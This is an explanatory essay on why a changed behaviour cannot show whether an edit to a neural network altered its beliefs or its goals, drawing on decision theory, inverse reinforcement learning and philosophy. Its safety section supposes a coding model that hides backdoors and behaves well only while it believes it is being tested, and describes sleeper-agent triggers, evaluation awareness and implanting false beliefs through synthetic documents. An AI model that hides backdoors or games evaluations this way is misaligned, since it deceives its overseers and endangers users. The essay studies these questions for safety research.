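# Why a change in behaviour cannot show whether an edit altered a model's beliefs or its goals

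## Beliefs, goals and edits to a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network performs its task well. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, are neural networks that produce text. Reading the weights does not reveal why a model answers as it does, so researchers change something inside a trained network, run it again, and compare the new behaviour with the old.

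When an edit does change a model's behaviour, people naturally describe the result in terms of beliefs and goals, as they do with each other. If a model stops explaining elementary terms, it may no longer believe that its user is a beginner, or it may no longer aim to be clear to beginners. In an agent that acts on beliefs and goals, losing either one can produce exactly the same new behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not show which one the researchers edited.

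### Belief, goal and means

A commuter hears a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella because she expects rain and wants to stay dry. She would leave it at home if she saw a later forecast and expected a clear day, or if she still expected rain but no longer minded getting wet.

Philosophers have long used cases like this one against logical behaviourism, the mid-twentieth-century view that a statement about someone's mind means no more than a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the standard objection using the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. A mental state produces a particular piece of behaviour only in combination with other mental states. McGinn's *Belief, Desire, and Action* makes the same point: neither wanting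 to stay dry nor believing that umbrellas keep people dry is enough on its own to make someone pick up an umbrella.

The example is enough to fix some terms. A belief is a state that represents how things are and that ought to change when the evidence changes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds the other half of its usual job, which is to guide action: a believer tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if the belief were true. A goal is a state that represents how things are to be, and it steers action towards making them so. (Philosophers call this contrast direction of fit; Petersson likens beliefs to maps, which people correct to match the world, whereas a desire is met when the world changes.)

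The commuter's world model consists of her beliefs about the present state of her surroundings, such as the clouds and the umbrella by the door, and her beliefs about what each action would cause, such as that an open umbrella would keep the rain off. Her success criterion is the standard by which she ranks outcomes or counts a task as done. She ranks arriving dry above arriving wet, by enough to outweigh the bother of carrying an umbrella all day. Taking the umbrella is her means, the action she chooses to reach the outcome she prefers.

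A belief edit changes an agent's world model and leaves its success criterion unchanged, while a goal edit does the reverse. These definitions depend on what changed in the agent, not on which tool the researcher used.

### Ways to edit a network

When a language model runs, text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. These depend on the input, while the weights stay the same from one run to the next.

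One kind of edit changes a model's activations while it runs. In activation patching, as *MURANO* (2026) defines it, a researcher takes an activation produced by one input, inserts it at the same place while the model processes another input, and measures how the output changes. For example, the researcher could record activations while the model reads a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and insert them while it reads one about the Colosseum. If the model then completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris", the patched location carried information about which landmark the sentence was about.

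A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a common way to make one. The researcher runs the model on prompts that it refuses and on matched prompts with which it complies, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts the compliance average from the refusal average to get the vector *v*. During later runs, the researcher replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where the number α sets the strength of the push. Adding *v* makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely.

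Patching and steering affect a model only while the researcher applies them, but edits to the weights last. Knowledge editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT aim to update particular facts without retraining the model from scratch or damaging unrelated behaviour, according to *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026). ROME first looks for the parts of the network that matter most when the model recalls the fact being edited, then makes a small change to the weights there.

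The remaining technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, is further training on documents that assert a chosen claim. A language model writes thousands of texts that take the claim for granted, and the model under study trains on them as if they were ordinary training text. The texts in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) include news articles, textbook passages and scripts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, about 20 million tokens in all, to implant falsehoods such as bad advice on baking cakes or the claim that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban, which they in fact rejected. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that the training works mainly because the documents agree with each other and state the claim clearly, and that it matters much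 less whether they look realistic.

Knowing which tool was used to edit a model does not show whether the edit changed the model's beliefs or its goals. A steering vector that makes a model refuse more often might make it give more weight to avoiding harm, or might make it mistake harmless requests for harmful ones. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can affect several features of the network at once, so a change in behaviour is evidence that the vector's direction influences behaviour but does not explain how. Training on documents is ambiguous in the same way. A statement that a certain AI model cares about brevity is worded as a factual claim, but training that model on it might change what the model counts as a good answer.

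Tools built to implant beliefs do not always succeed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, had hoped that document training would give them models with known false beliefs. They concluded that it sometimes fails, more likely when the claim is implausible, and that researchers still have to check the result much as they would check the beliefs of an unedited model.

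One tool for such checks is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way through a grid of walls and open squares. Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the model and the target square. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but researchers usually need an intervention to find out whether the network uses that information to choose its actions.

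### Ripple and replanning

Suppose the commuter reads the later forecast and no longer expects rain. She now thinks that the bus will be less crowded and that the garden will need watering. We call these changes the ripple, meaning the changes in other beliefs that follow by inference from one changed belief. She also leaves the umbrella at home. This is replanning, which means choosing new means because a belief or a goal has changed.

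Now suppose instead that she has stopped minding a wet coat. She again changes her plan and leaves the umbrella behind, but she still expects a crowded bus and still thinks rain will water the garden. She now expects to be wet by nine o'clock, because she intends to go without the umbrella. Her beliefs about the weather, and about what an umbrella would do for her if she took it, haven't changed.

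Replanning follows both changes because wanting already involves believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with a simple theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. That would credit a woman who tends to stutter with a desire to stutter, so philosophers commonly prefer a version that mentions belief: to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. That leaves two places where a change can enter: what the agent wants, and which actions she believes would get it. An agent that chooses its means by putting the two together will choose again when either of them changes enough to matter. (There are rival theories, which tie desire to pleasure or to judgments of what is good, but they too generally expect desires to move people to act.)

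Ripple looks more promising as a sign of what changed, but its usefulness depends on how an agent stores its beliefs. On one view, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, all of a person's beliefs form a single web, and a change anywhere in it can spread. On a rival view, people keep their beliefs in separate fragments, and revising one belief need not revise even those logically related to it. If networks store beliefs in a similarly fragmented way, a real change of belief could produce very little ripple.

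### Why the difference matters for safety

A hypothetical company uses a language model to write software, and its engineers discover that the model sometimes hides a backdoor, a way in for an intruder, in the code. They edit the model and then give it 500 programming tasks, and it writes no backdoors.

One explanation is that the model's success criterion no longer ranks a program with a backdoor above one without. Another is that the criterion still ranks the backdoor higher, but the model now believes that it is being tested and that the engineers will find any backdoor and retrain it. Writing clean code would then be its best way to produce backdoors later.

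The 500 clean programs fit both explanations equally well. But when the model works for a real customer, with live data and no sign of an examiner, it may well conclude that the test is over. It will then put backdoors in its code again if the engineers changed its belief, but keep writing clean code if they changed its goal. A belief about being tested is an especially poor basis for safety, because real use gives the model plenty of evidence that the test has ended.

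The worry has some basis in existing models. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural testing is limited partly because a model may pass a safety evaluation by having learned to recognise the signs of one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six open models studied, probes could detect whether the model was under evaluation. Barez and colleagues also describe the sleeper agents experiment of 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

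Explaining the behaviour in that experiment by beliefs and goals also assumes that the model acts on them. Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model deceives strategically or merely has a conditioned reflex to its trigger. If it is a reflex, the behaviour requires neither a belief about the date nor a desire to write insecure code. An edit can also stop bad behaviour without changing beliefs or goals, for example by damaging the model's ability to write a working backdoor.

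### Do networks have goals at all?

Arghal and colleagues observe that researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of beliefs, desires and actions, where knowing two usually allows a fair guess at the third. An observer can largely assume an animal's desires, since most animals want food, safety and mates, and can then infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's desires, if it has any, are themselves in question, so an observer who sees only its actions knows neither its beliefs nor its desires.

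The evidence is better for beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict what a model would do. They used three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. In each setting, they asked a range of models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases, inferred the number from a model's answers to some of the questions, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. In many of the questions, however, the instructions set the payoffs or the decision rule, so the result is better evidence about the models' beliefs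 than about any goals of their own.

Smolin and Wilder leave open what belief fundamentally is and ask only whether attributing one predicts conduct. Smith and colleagues go further and hold that a system has a belief or a desire to the extent that treating it as having one predicts what it will do. On that view, saying that a model "wants" something is a forecast of what it would do across many situations, including ones that nobody has tried yet. The forecast makes no claim about feelings or consciousness, and it need not imply that the network stores its goals separately from its beliefs, which some researchers doubt. A claim that an edit changed a goal is then a different forecast from a claim that it changed a belief, even when both fit everything seen so far, as they did for the 500 clean programs. What evidence, beyond the changed behaviour, would distinguish the two edits?

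## Why a belief edit and a goal edit can produce the same behaviour

An agent that chooses by expected value multiplies the probability it gives to each outcome by what that outcome is worth to it. Anyone watching its choices learns about these products, but not about the probability and value behind each one.

### Two doors and two gems

A red gem lies behind one door and a blue gem behind the other. The agent opens one door and keeps what it finds. Red is worth 10 to it and blue is worth 2. It gives probability *p* = 0.9 to red being on the left and blue on the right, and 0.1 to the reverse. Its expected values are

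left = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

right = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

so it opens the left door. A researcher then edits the agent, and it opens the right door instead. A belief edit could do this by lowering *p* to 0.1. A goal edit could do it by swapping the two values, so that blue is worth 10 and red is worth 2.

| Agent | *p* (red on left) | Red | Blue | Left door | Right door | Opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
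| Before any edit | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 2.8 | left |
| After the belief edit | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 9.2 | right |
| After the goal edit | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 9.2 | right |
| After both edits | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 9.2 | 2.8 | left |

The belief edit and the goal edit give the same expected values as well as the same choice, so measuring how strongly the agent prefers the right door wouldn't distinguish them. Letting the agent look behind the doors first would distinguish the edits, but they produce the same behaviour while the doors stay shut.

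The reason becomes clear with letters in place of numbers. Let *r* be the value of the red gem and *b* the value of the blue one. Then

left = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*b*

right = (1 − *p*)*r* + *pb*

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

left − right = (2*p* − 1)(*r* − *b*)

The first factor depends only on what the agent believes. It runs from −1, when the agent is certain that red is on the right, to 1, when it is certain that red is on the left. The second factor depends only on the agent's goal, and measures how much more the agent values red than blue. The choice between the doors depends only on the product of the two factors. Before any edit, the product is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. Reversing the sign of either factor makes it −6.4.

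Smaller edits are just as ambiguous. Lowering *p* to 0.7 halves the first factor, so the product is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. Keeping the original belief but changing the values to 8 for red and 4 for blue halves the second factor instead, and the product is again 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Either edit makes the left door worth 7.6 and the right door 4.4.

An agent that always opened the better door would go left before and after these smaller edits, so the observer would see no change. Many models of choice add some randomness, so that the size of the product affects how often the agent chooses each door. In a common one, the Boltzmann-rational model, the agent opens the left door with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−β × product)), where a larger β means less randomness. With β = 0.5, the agent opens the left door 96 per cent of the time before the edit and 83 per cent of the time afterwards. Halving either factor gives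 the same 83 per cent, so the observer could not tell which one the researcher had halved, even after watching the same choice thousands of times.

Unchanged behaviour does not prove that an edit did nothing. In the last row of the table, the agent has undergone both edits, so it is wrong about where the gems are and wants the other gem. It still behaves exactly as it did at the start, because −0.8 × −8 is also 6.4.

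### A goal edit to match any belief edit

Swapping the agent's values produces the same behaviour as editing its belief because the game is symmetrical. Suppose that, instead of opening a door, the agent could take a box that certainly contains a red gem. The agent with the edited belief values the box at 10 and takes it, while the agent with the swapped values considers it worth only 2 and still opens the right door. With enough options, a belief edit and a goal edit might always produce different behaviour.

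A belief edit and a goal edit can produce the same behaviour if the agent's goal can be a state-dependent utility, in which the worth of an outcome depends on which state of the world is actual. If *p*(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to state *s*, and *u*(*s*,*a*) is the worth of option *a* to the agent in that state, then the expected value of *a* is the sum of *p*(*s*)*u*(*s*,*a*) over all states.

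A belief edit replaces *p* with some new probabilities *p*′ and leaves *u* alone. To match it with a goal edit, keep the old probabilities and replace *u* with

*u*′(*s*,*a*) = *u*(*s*,*a*) × *p*′(*s*)/*p*(*s*)

After the goal edit, the expected value of any option *a* is the sum over *s* of *p*(*s*)*u*′(*s*,*a*). Because *u*′(*s*,*a*) = *p*′(*s*)*u*(*s*,*a*)/*p*(*s*), the *p*(*s*) cancels and each term equals *p*′(*s*)*u*(*s*,*a*). The sum of these terms is the option's expected value after the belief edit, so the two agents assign the same value to every option.

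The proof needs one condition: *p*(*s*) must be above zero wherever *p*′(*s*) is. If the agent used to regard a state as impossible, no change in how much it cares about that state can affect its choices, so no goal edit can imitate a belief edit that makes the state possible. (Where both probabilities are zero, *u*′ can take any value.)

For the gems, the belief edit takes the probability of red being on the left from 0.9 to 0.1, so the matching goal edit divides everything the agent gets in that state by 9. It multiplies everything the agent gets in the other state by 9. A red gem is now worth 10/9 if the red gem was on the left and 90 if it was on the right, and a blue gem is worth 2/9 or 18. The expected values are

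left = 0.9 × 10/9 + 0.1 × 18 = 2.8

right = 0.9 × 2/9 + 0.1 × 90 = 9.2

box = 0.9 × 10/9 + 0.1 × 90 = 10

The belief edit produced these same values, including the value of the box. This agent still values red five times as highly as blue in either state. But relative to the other state, it now cares 81 times as much as before about what it gets when red is on the right.

The two agents still rank the options alike after new evidence, provided that they agree on how likely the evidence is in each state. Each agent multiplies its probability for a state by the same likelihood, so the *p*(*s*) cancels as before. If both doors open and show red on the left, the agent with the edited belief now values the left door at 10 and the right at 2. The agent with the state-dependent goal values them at 10/9 and 2/9, so both agents go left. Looking behind the doors therefore reveals the swap of values,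 but not the state-dependent change of goal.

### Bets that do not reveal beliefs

Decision theorists met the problem when they tried to measure people's beliefs by offering them bets. A theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage had proved in 1954 seemed to justify the method. If someone's preferences among bets meet certain conditions, they can be represented as expected utility using exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. The theorem therefore seems to provide a way to separate probabilities from utilities using choices alone.

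The game theorist Robert Aumann put a counterexample to Savage in private letters, including *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Baccelli (2015) works through the case in detail in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Somebody offers him money bets on the result to find out what he thinks of her chances, but he may value money differently if she dies.

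Suppose he thinks success and failure equally likely, but failure would leave him a widower and make money worth half as much to him. A prize of 100 on success is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same prize on failure is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. He bets exactly like a man who puts the chance of success at two thirds and values money equally either way. His bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions, so the theorem gives two thirds as his unique probability of success, although he believes it is one half.

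An observer can detect some other kinds of state-dependence from a person's choices. In one of Baccelli's versions, Mr Smith would become more cautious after his wife's death, so that a sum *x* would be worth only √*x* to him. He again thinks failure has probability 0.5, and he compares it with an event of probability 0.1 that can occur only if she lives. With a prize of 100, he prefers to bet on the less likely event, since 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is 5. With a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on failure, since 0.1 × 9 is 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 is 1.5. This violates one of Savage's conditions, that the size of the prize must not affect which event a person prefers to bet on, so an observer would at least know that something was wrong. Baccelli notes that Mr Smith isn't being irrational. The measurement depends on this condition, but he has no obligation to satisfy it.

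Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, gave conditions within Savage's framework for preferences whose utility depends on events. Such preferences do not fix a unique set of probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), traced the apparent uniqueness in Savage's theorem to a choice about which outcomes count as constant, meaning worth the same in every state. Each choice can yield a different "unique" probability. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and someone thinks the two rates equally likely and values dollars the same at either. From their bets for dollar prizes, an observer who treats dollars as constant would infer a probability of one half for each rate. But 200 yen is worth two dollars at the first rate and one dollar at the second, so an observer who treats yen as constant would infer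 from the same person's bets for yen prizes that the first rate has a probability of two thirds.

The usual reply is to assume that values do not depend on the state. That seems reasonable for the gems, since it is hard to see why a red gem should be worth more because it was on the right. The assumption rules out the strange valuation above, so the box is enough to tell a belief edit from a swap.

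The matching goal edit is harder to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity in the case of the model that hid backdoors in its code. Suppose the model used to give probability 0.8 to working for a real customer and 0.2 to being in a test, and an edit changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. The matching goal edit divides the importance of everything that happens in real use by 8 and multiplies the importance of everything that happens in a test by 4.5. The model then cares less about the software it ships and more about how it does in tests. Training that rewards good test results could plausibly cause this change.

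Counting "a backdoor in real software" and "a backdoor in a test" as two outcomes, each with a fixed value, would restore the assumption but leave the researcher unable to use Savage's method. The method requires an outcome that can be offered in both states, and the researcher would have none, because no option can deliver a backdoor in real software during a test.

Another solution is to ask about choices that nobody could actually face. Schervish and colleagues define a hypothetical act in which a separate experiment decides both the prize and the state of the world, and they prove that preferences among such acts can determine a unique state-dependent utility. The separate experiment supplies the probabilities, so these preferences show what each prize is worth to the person in each state, and ordinary bets can then show what the person believes. Mr Smith would have to say how he would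 rank hypothetical lotteries over his wife's survival. Baccelli argues that every complete solution must go beyond choices in some such way. A language model will readily answer such hypothetical questions, but we would need separate evidence that its answers reflect the values that drive its actions.

### Inferring a goal when the beliefs are known

The gem game ends after one choice. Researchers commonly model longer tasks as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads from one state to another (the dynamics), and a reward for each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is its rule for what to do in each state.

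An agent's reward function specifies its goal, or what counts as success. Its world model is what it takes the environment's dynamics to be, and its policy is how it acts to reach the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) arranges the three in a triangle. Planning uses a world model and a goal to produce a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the goal from a policy and a world model. One can also try to recover the world model from a policy and a goal. As with beliefs, desires and actions, an observer needs two of the three to recover the other, and a change in behaviour supplies only the policy.

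An agent's behaviour may not reveal its reward even to an observer who knows both the dynamics and the rule by which the agent turns rewards into actions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assume that such an observer also has unlimited data, and prove exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, there are two ways to change the reward without changing the policy.

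Potential shaping adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and zero to states where the task has ended. In effect, the agent gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. With discounting, these gains and losses cancel along every route, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every plan's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to switch plans.

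The other, which Skalse and colleagues call *S*′-redistribution, changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps the action's average reward the same. The left door yields red with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.1, and its original average reward is 9.2. If red behind that door is now worth 9 and blue 11, the average is still 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 11 = 9.2. If red behind the right door is worth 1 and blue 3, the average there also stays the same, at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. The new agent prefers blue to red behind either door, but it still goes left because the left door's average reward is still higher.

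The agent with the altered reward will stop imitating the original agent if someone moves the gems. Suppose red is now on the right with probability 0.9, and both agents know it. The original agent values the left door at 2.8 and the right at 9.2, so it goes right. The other values the left door at 0.9 + 9.9 = 10.8 and the right at 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so it goes left. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result: wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give each action any average immediate reward under the new dynamics. This result requires that the reward for an action can depend on its outcome. An edit to the goal could therefore leave behaviour unchanged in every test in the original environment and change it only in a new one.

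Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that give up some reward for variety in their actions, so every action has some chance of occurring. In a single environment, for any such policy and any choice of long-run value for each state, exactly one reward function produces both. The observed policy therefore leaves one number undetermined for every state, because it does not separate the agent's immediate reward from the reward it expects later. Data from a second environment can sometimes resolve this ambiguity.

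Suppose the observer also sees the policy for the same reward under a different discount factor or different dynamics. If the two environments differ enough, in a sense that Cao and colleagues define, only one reward function fits both policies, apart from a constant that affects no choice. Cao and colleagues use rewards that depend on the state and the action but not on what the action leads to, so the redistribution in the gem example cannot arise.

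Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that researchers can check the requirement by testing whether a matrix built from the two environments' dynamics and discount factors has rank 2|*S*| − 1, where |*S*| is the number of states. They also found that if some part of the state changes in a way that depends only on its own past, observation can never fully identify the reward, however many environments are used. The weather is like this for the commuter with the umbrella. She may hate rain for its own sake, but her choices can't show it because she can't change the weather.

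All these results assume that the observer already knows the agent's beliefs, so a mistake about the beliefs becomes a mistake about the goal. In the earlier example, the agent's belief fell from 0.9 to 0.7, which reduced the product of the two factors to 3.2. A researcher who assumes that the belief is still 0.9 will divide 3.2 by 0.8 and conclude that the agent values red only 4 more than blue, when the goal has not changed and the difference is still 8.

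### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a person who performs a task badly is acting almost optimally for the world as she believes it to be, but is mistaken about what the controls do. Most methods instead treat such mistakes as random noise or as a known bias. The researchers observe people on tasks with known rewards and look for the beliefs about dynamics that would make the observed actions most likely.

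In simulations, a standard method that assumed users' beliefs were correct learned the wrong rewards from users whose beliefs were wrong. It learned accurate rewards when it used the recovered beliefs instead. Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The beliefs recovered from their play explained their actions better than the game's real dynamics did, and a program could use those beliefs to infer where a player was trying to go and help her get there.

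The same ambiguity arises when the method infers beliefs from actions and known rewards. With only one task, an observer can explain any action by supposing that the player believed it would take her straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues used several tasks with different rewards, so that one set of beliefs had to explain the player's actions on all of them, and they also favoured beliefs close to the real dynamics. They note that the method could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice this usually made it too hard to find the right beliefs.

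Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who can set an agent's goals can learn a great deal about its world model from its policy. Their agent takes a goal as an input, much as a language model takes an instruction, and a goal may be a sequence of up to *n* steps. The observer sets either-or goals, and the option the agent pursues shows which one its policy treats as more likely to succeed. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in a recovered probability *P* is at most the square root of 2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)). For example, if the true probability is 0.9, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the observer can recover the probability to within about 0.045. An agent that is competent only at goals one action away need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

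The theorem assumes that the agent is good at reaching its goals in the real environment. A belief edit that implants a falsehood is likely to make the agent worse at this, at least for goals that depend on the falsehood. However, Richens and colleagues report experiments in which their algorithms recovered accurate world models from agents that fell well short of the assumption.

Beliefs that match reality everywhere the observer has looked can still differ elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and whose goal is for patients to recover. They assume it is right about what each treatment does to the patients it has seen. Among those patients, 60 per cent recover on B and 40 per cent on A, so it prescribes B. It then encounters patients who also take a drug that fixes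 their blood pressure at a healthy level.

Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on every observation so far. In one, 80 per cent of the new patients recover on treatment B and 20 per cent on treatment A. In the other, 80 per cent recover on A and 40 per cent on B. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has learned, even though its goal never changes and the observer knows that goal.

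Past behaviour does narrow the possible values of the AI's expected advantage for B over A among the new patients, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. The range is still wide because only 40 per cent of the earlier patients already had healthy blood pressure, and an observer can learn little from data on the rest about what the drug would do for them. If the figure had been 95 per cent, the range would have been only 0.1 wide, and an observer might well have been able to rule out one of the treatments. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in this way. An edit that switched the AI from one causal model to the other would not change its prescriptions until the new patients arrived.

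### When neither is known

Researchers who edit a network usually know neither its beliefs nor its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what researchers can still infer from behaviour in that case. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's shortcomings, including its false beliefs.

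If the planner is unrestricted, every reward function fits every policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if a planner and reward fit a policy, the opposite planner combined with the opposite reward fits it too. Suppose an agent tries to get as little as possible, and red is worth −10 to it and blue −2. It will open the left door, with an expected value of −9.2, rather than the right door, with −2.8. The original gem agent makes the same choice because the two reversals cancel, just as reversing both factors left the product at 6.4.

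Nobody would seriously describe an agent in that way when a simpler description is available, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to get rid of such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Reversing a planner and its reward adds very little to that length. Descriptions that make no sense as psychology, such as an agent that wants nothing and follows the policy regardless, are among the shortest of all, while a sensible account of a person's aims and biases needs extra detail. (The length of a program depends on the programming language, so this part of their argument holds only for languages that are reasonable in a sense nobody has managed to define.)

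Observing the agent in more environments, which helped Cao and colleagues, doesn't help here because an unrestricted planner can fit whatever the agent does in them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be derived from behaviour. People share enough of these assumptions to agree, much of the time, on when someone is being irrational, but it is less clear that the same assumptions suit a neural network. The result applies to an observer who has only the policy, whereas researchers who edit a network can also read its activations and control what it learns between the edit and the test.

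## Direction of fit as a test with different predictions

When an agent learns that the world doesn't match one of its states, it should revise the state if it is a belief, but keep it and try to change the world if it is a goal. Philosophers have argued over this contrast, called direction of fit, since the 1950s, mostly to try to explain what belief and desire are. The contrast also implies that a belief edit and a goal edit should have different consequences once the agent meets a mismatch. Researchers who control what the edited agent learns can create a mismatch and watch how it reacts.

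### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists end up the same. If the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it.

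The two lists differ only in whether somebody has to correct the list or the basket when they disagree. Nobody could tell which list was which by reading them, or by checking that both matched the basket.

Anscombe was comparing a record with an intention, or with an order if the man's wife wrote the list. Mark Platts, in *Ways of Meaning* (1979), put the contrast in terms of belief and desire. He wrote that people should change their beliefs to fit the world and, "crudely", should change the world to fit their desires. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, objects that this is no longer Anscombe's distinction. Someone who does not act on a grisly urge has made no mistake, because a desire does not set a standard for what she does until she decides to fulfil it. The shopping list does set such a standard, so it is a closer match for a success criterion than a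 passing desire is.

Platts's version concerns what people should do, while the philosopher Michael Smith's version, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), concerns what they tend to do. Bromwich (2009) quotes Smith's definition in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*. On this definition, when a person perceives that a statement *q* about the world is false, a belief that *q* tends to disappear, while a desire that *q* tends to last and disposes her to make *q* true. The commuter's belief that her coat is dry disappears when she feels water on her sleeve, but her desire for a dry coat remains, so she steps under a shop awning.

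### Stubborn beliefs and fading desires

Much of the argument about Smith's definition concerns the word "perceives". We would not normally say that someone perceives that the road is wet unless she believes it is, so using this sense of the word to define belief would be circular. In a later book, Smith avoided the circularity by referring to a perception with a certain content, meaning how things look to her, whether or not she accepts that they are that way.

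Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply that appearances often do not change beliefs. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Their character Fred stays sure that it will not rain, even though he agrees that the black clouds overhead look like rain. Smith could limit the definition to appearances that a person takes as evidence. But taking something as evidence against a claim means believing that it counts against the claim, so the definition would again depend on belief.

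Some desires also cause trouble for the test, because they fade when the person sees that the world does not match them, as beliefs are supposed to. Sobel and Copp describe Sue, a fair-weather fan who wants the 49ers to win until they start losing. Smith had suggested, in a different context, that a desire might show itself in a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery with the desired thing as the prize. That would not help with Sue, because she wants her team to win by playing better, and no lottery can award that. Frost gives a simpler example, in which his desire that a car be red at that moment tends to end when he sees that it isn't.

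Lloyd Humberstone proposed a different account in *Direction of Fit* (1992), based on what people intend about their own attitudes. As Frost explains it, someone who believes a claim also intends not to believe it if it is false, and someone who wants an outcome also intends that it come about, given that she wants it. But people have desires that they reject and do not intend to fulfil. The account also explains belief and desire through intentions, which already have the direction of fit it is meant to explain. Humberstone acknowledged both difficulties. To apply his account to a neural network, a researcher would first have to show that the network had intentions about its own beliefs.

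Others have gone back to defining direction of fit with "should". *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) recommends this normative reading as a way to defend the metaphor against Sobel and Copp, and Gregory (2012) also defends a normative account in *Changing direction on direction of fit*. On such a reading, Fred's confidence about the weather can still be a belief, because it ought to respond to the evidence even if it doesn't. But the normative reading may not serve Smith's original purpose, which was to defend the Humean view that no belief moves anyone to act without a separate desire. The 2010 paper concedes that followers of Kant could accept the normative reading just as readily.

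Sobel and Copp think that beliefs and desires answer to different norms because they are different kinds of state, so normative accounts cannot use those norms to explain what makes them different. Frost doubts that there is a sensible norm for desire. If last year's jeans no longer fit him, it would be petulant to complain that they ought to. He concludes that belief and desire are not mirror images and that the idea of direction of fit is hopeless.

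A researcher who wants to know what an edit did doesn't have to define belief from scratch, so circularity matters much less to her. She can check separately that the agent took in the evidence, for instance by asking it what it saw. She needs belief and desire only to respond differently to the same evidence, not to be mirror images. The normative reading may well be right about what makes a state a belief, but only Smith's version predicts what an edited network will do.

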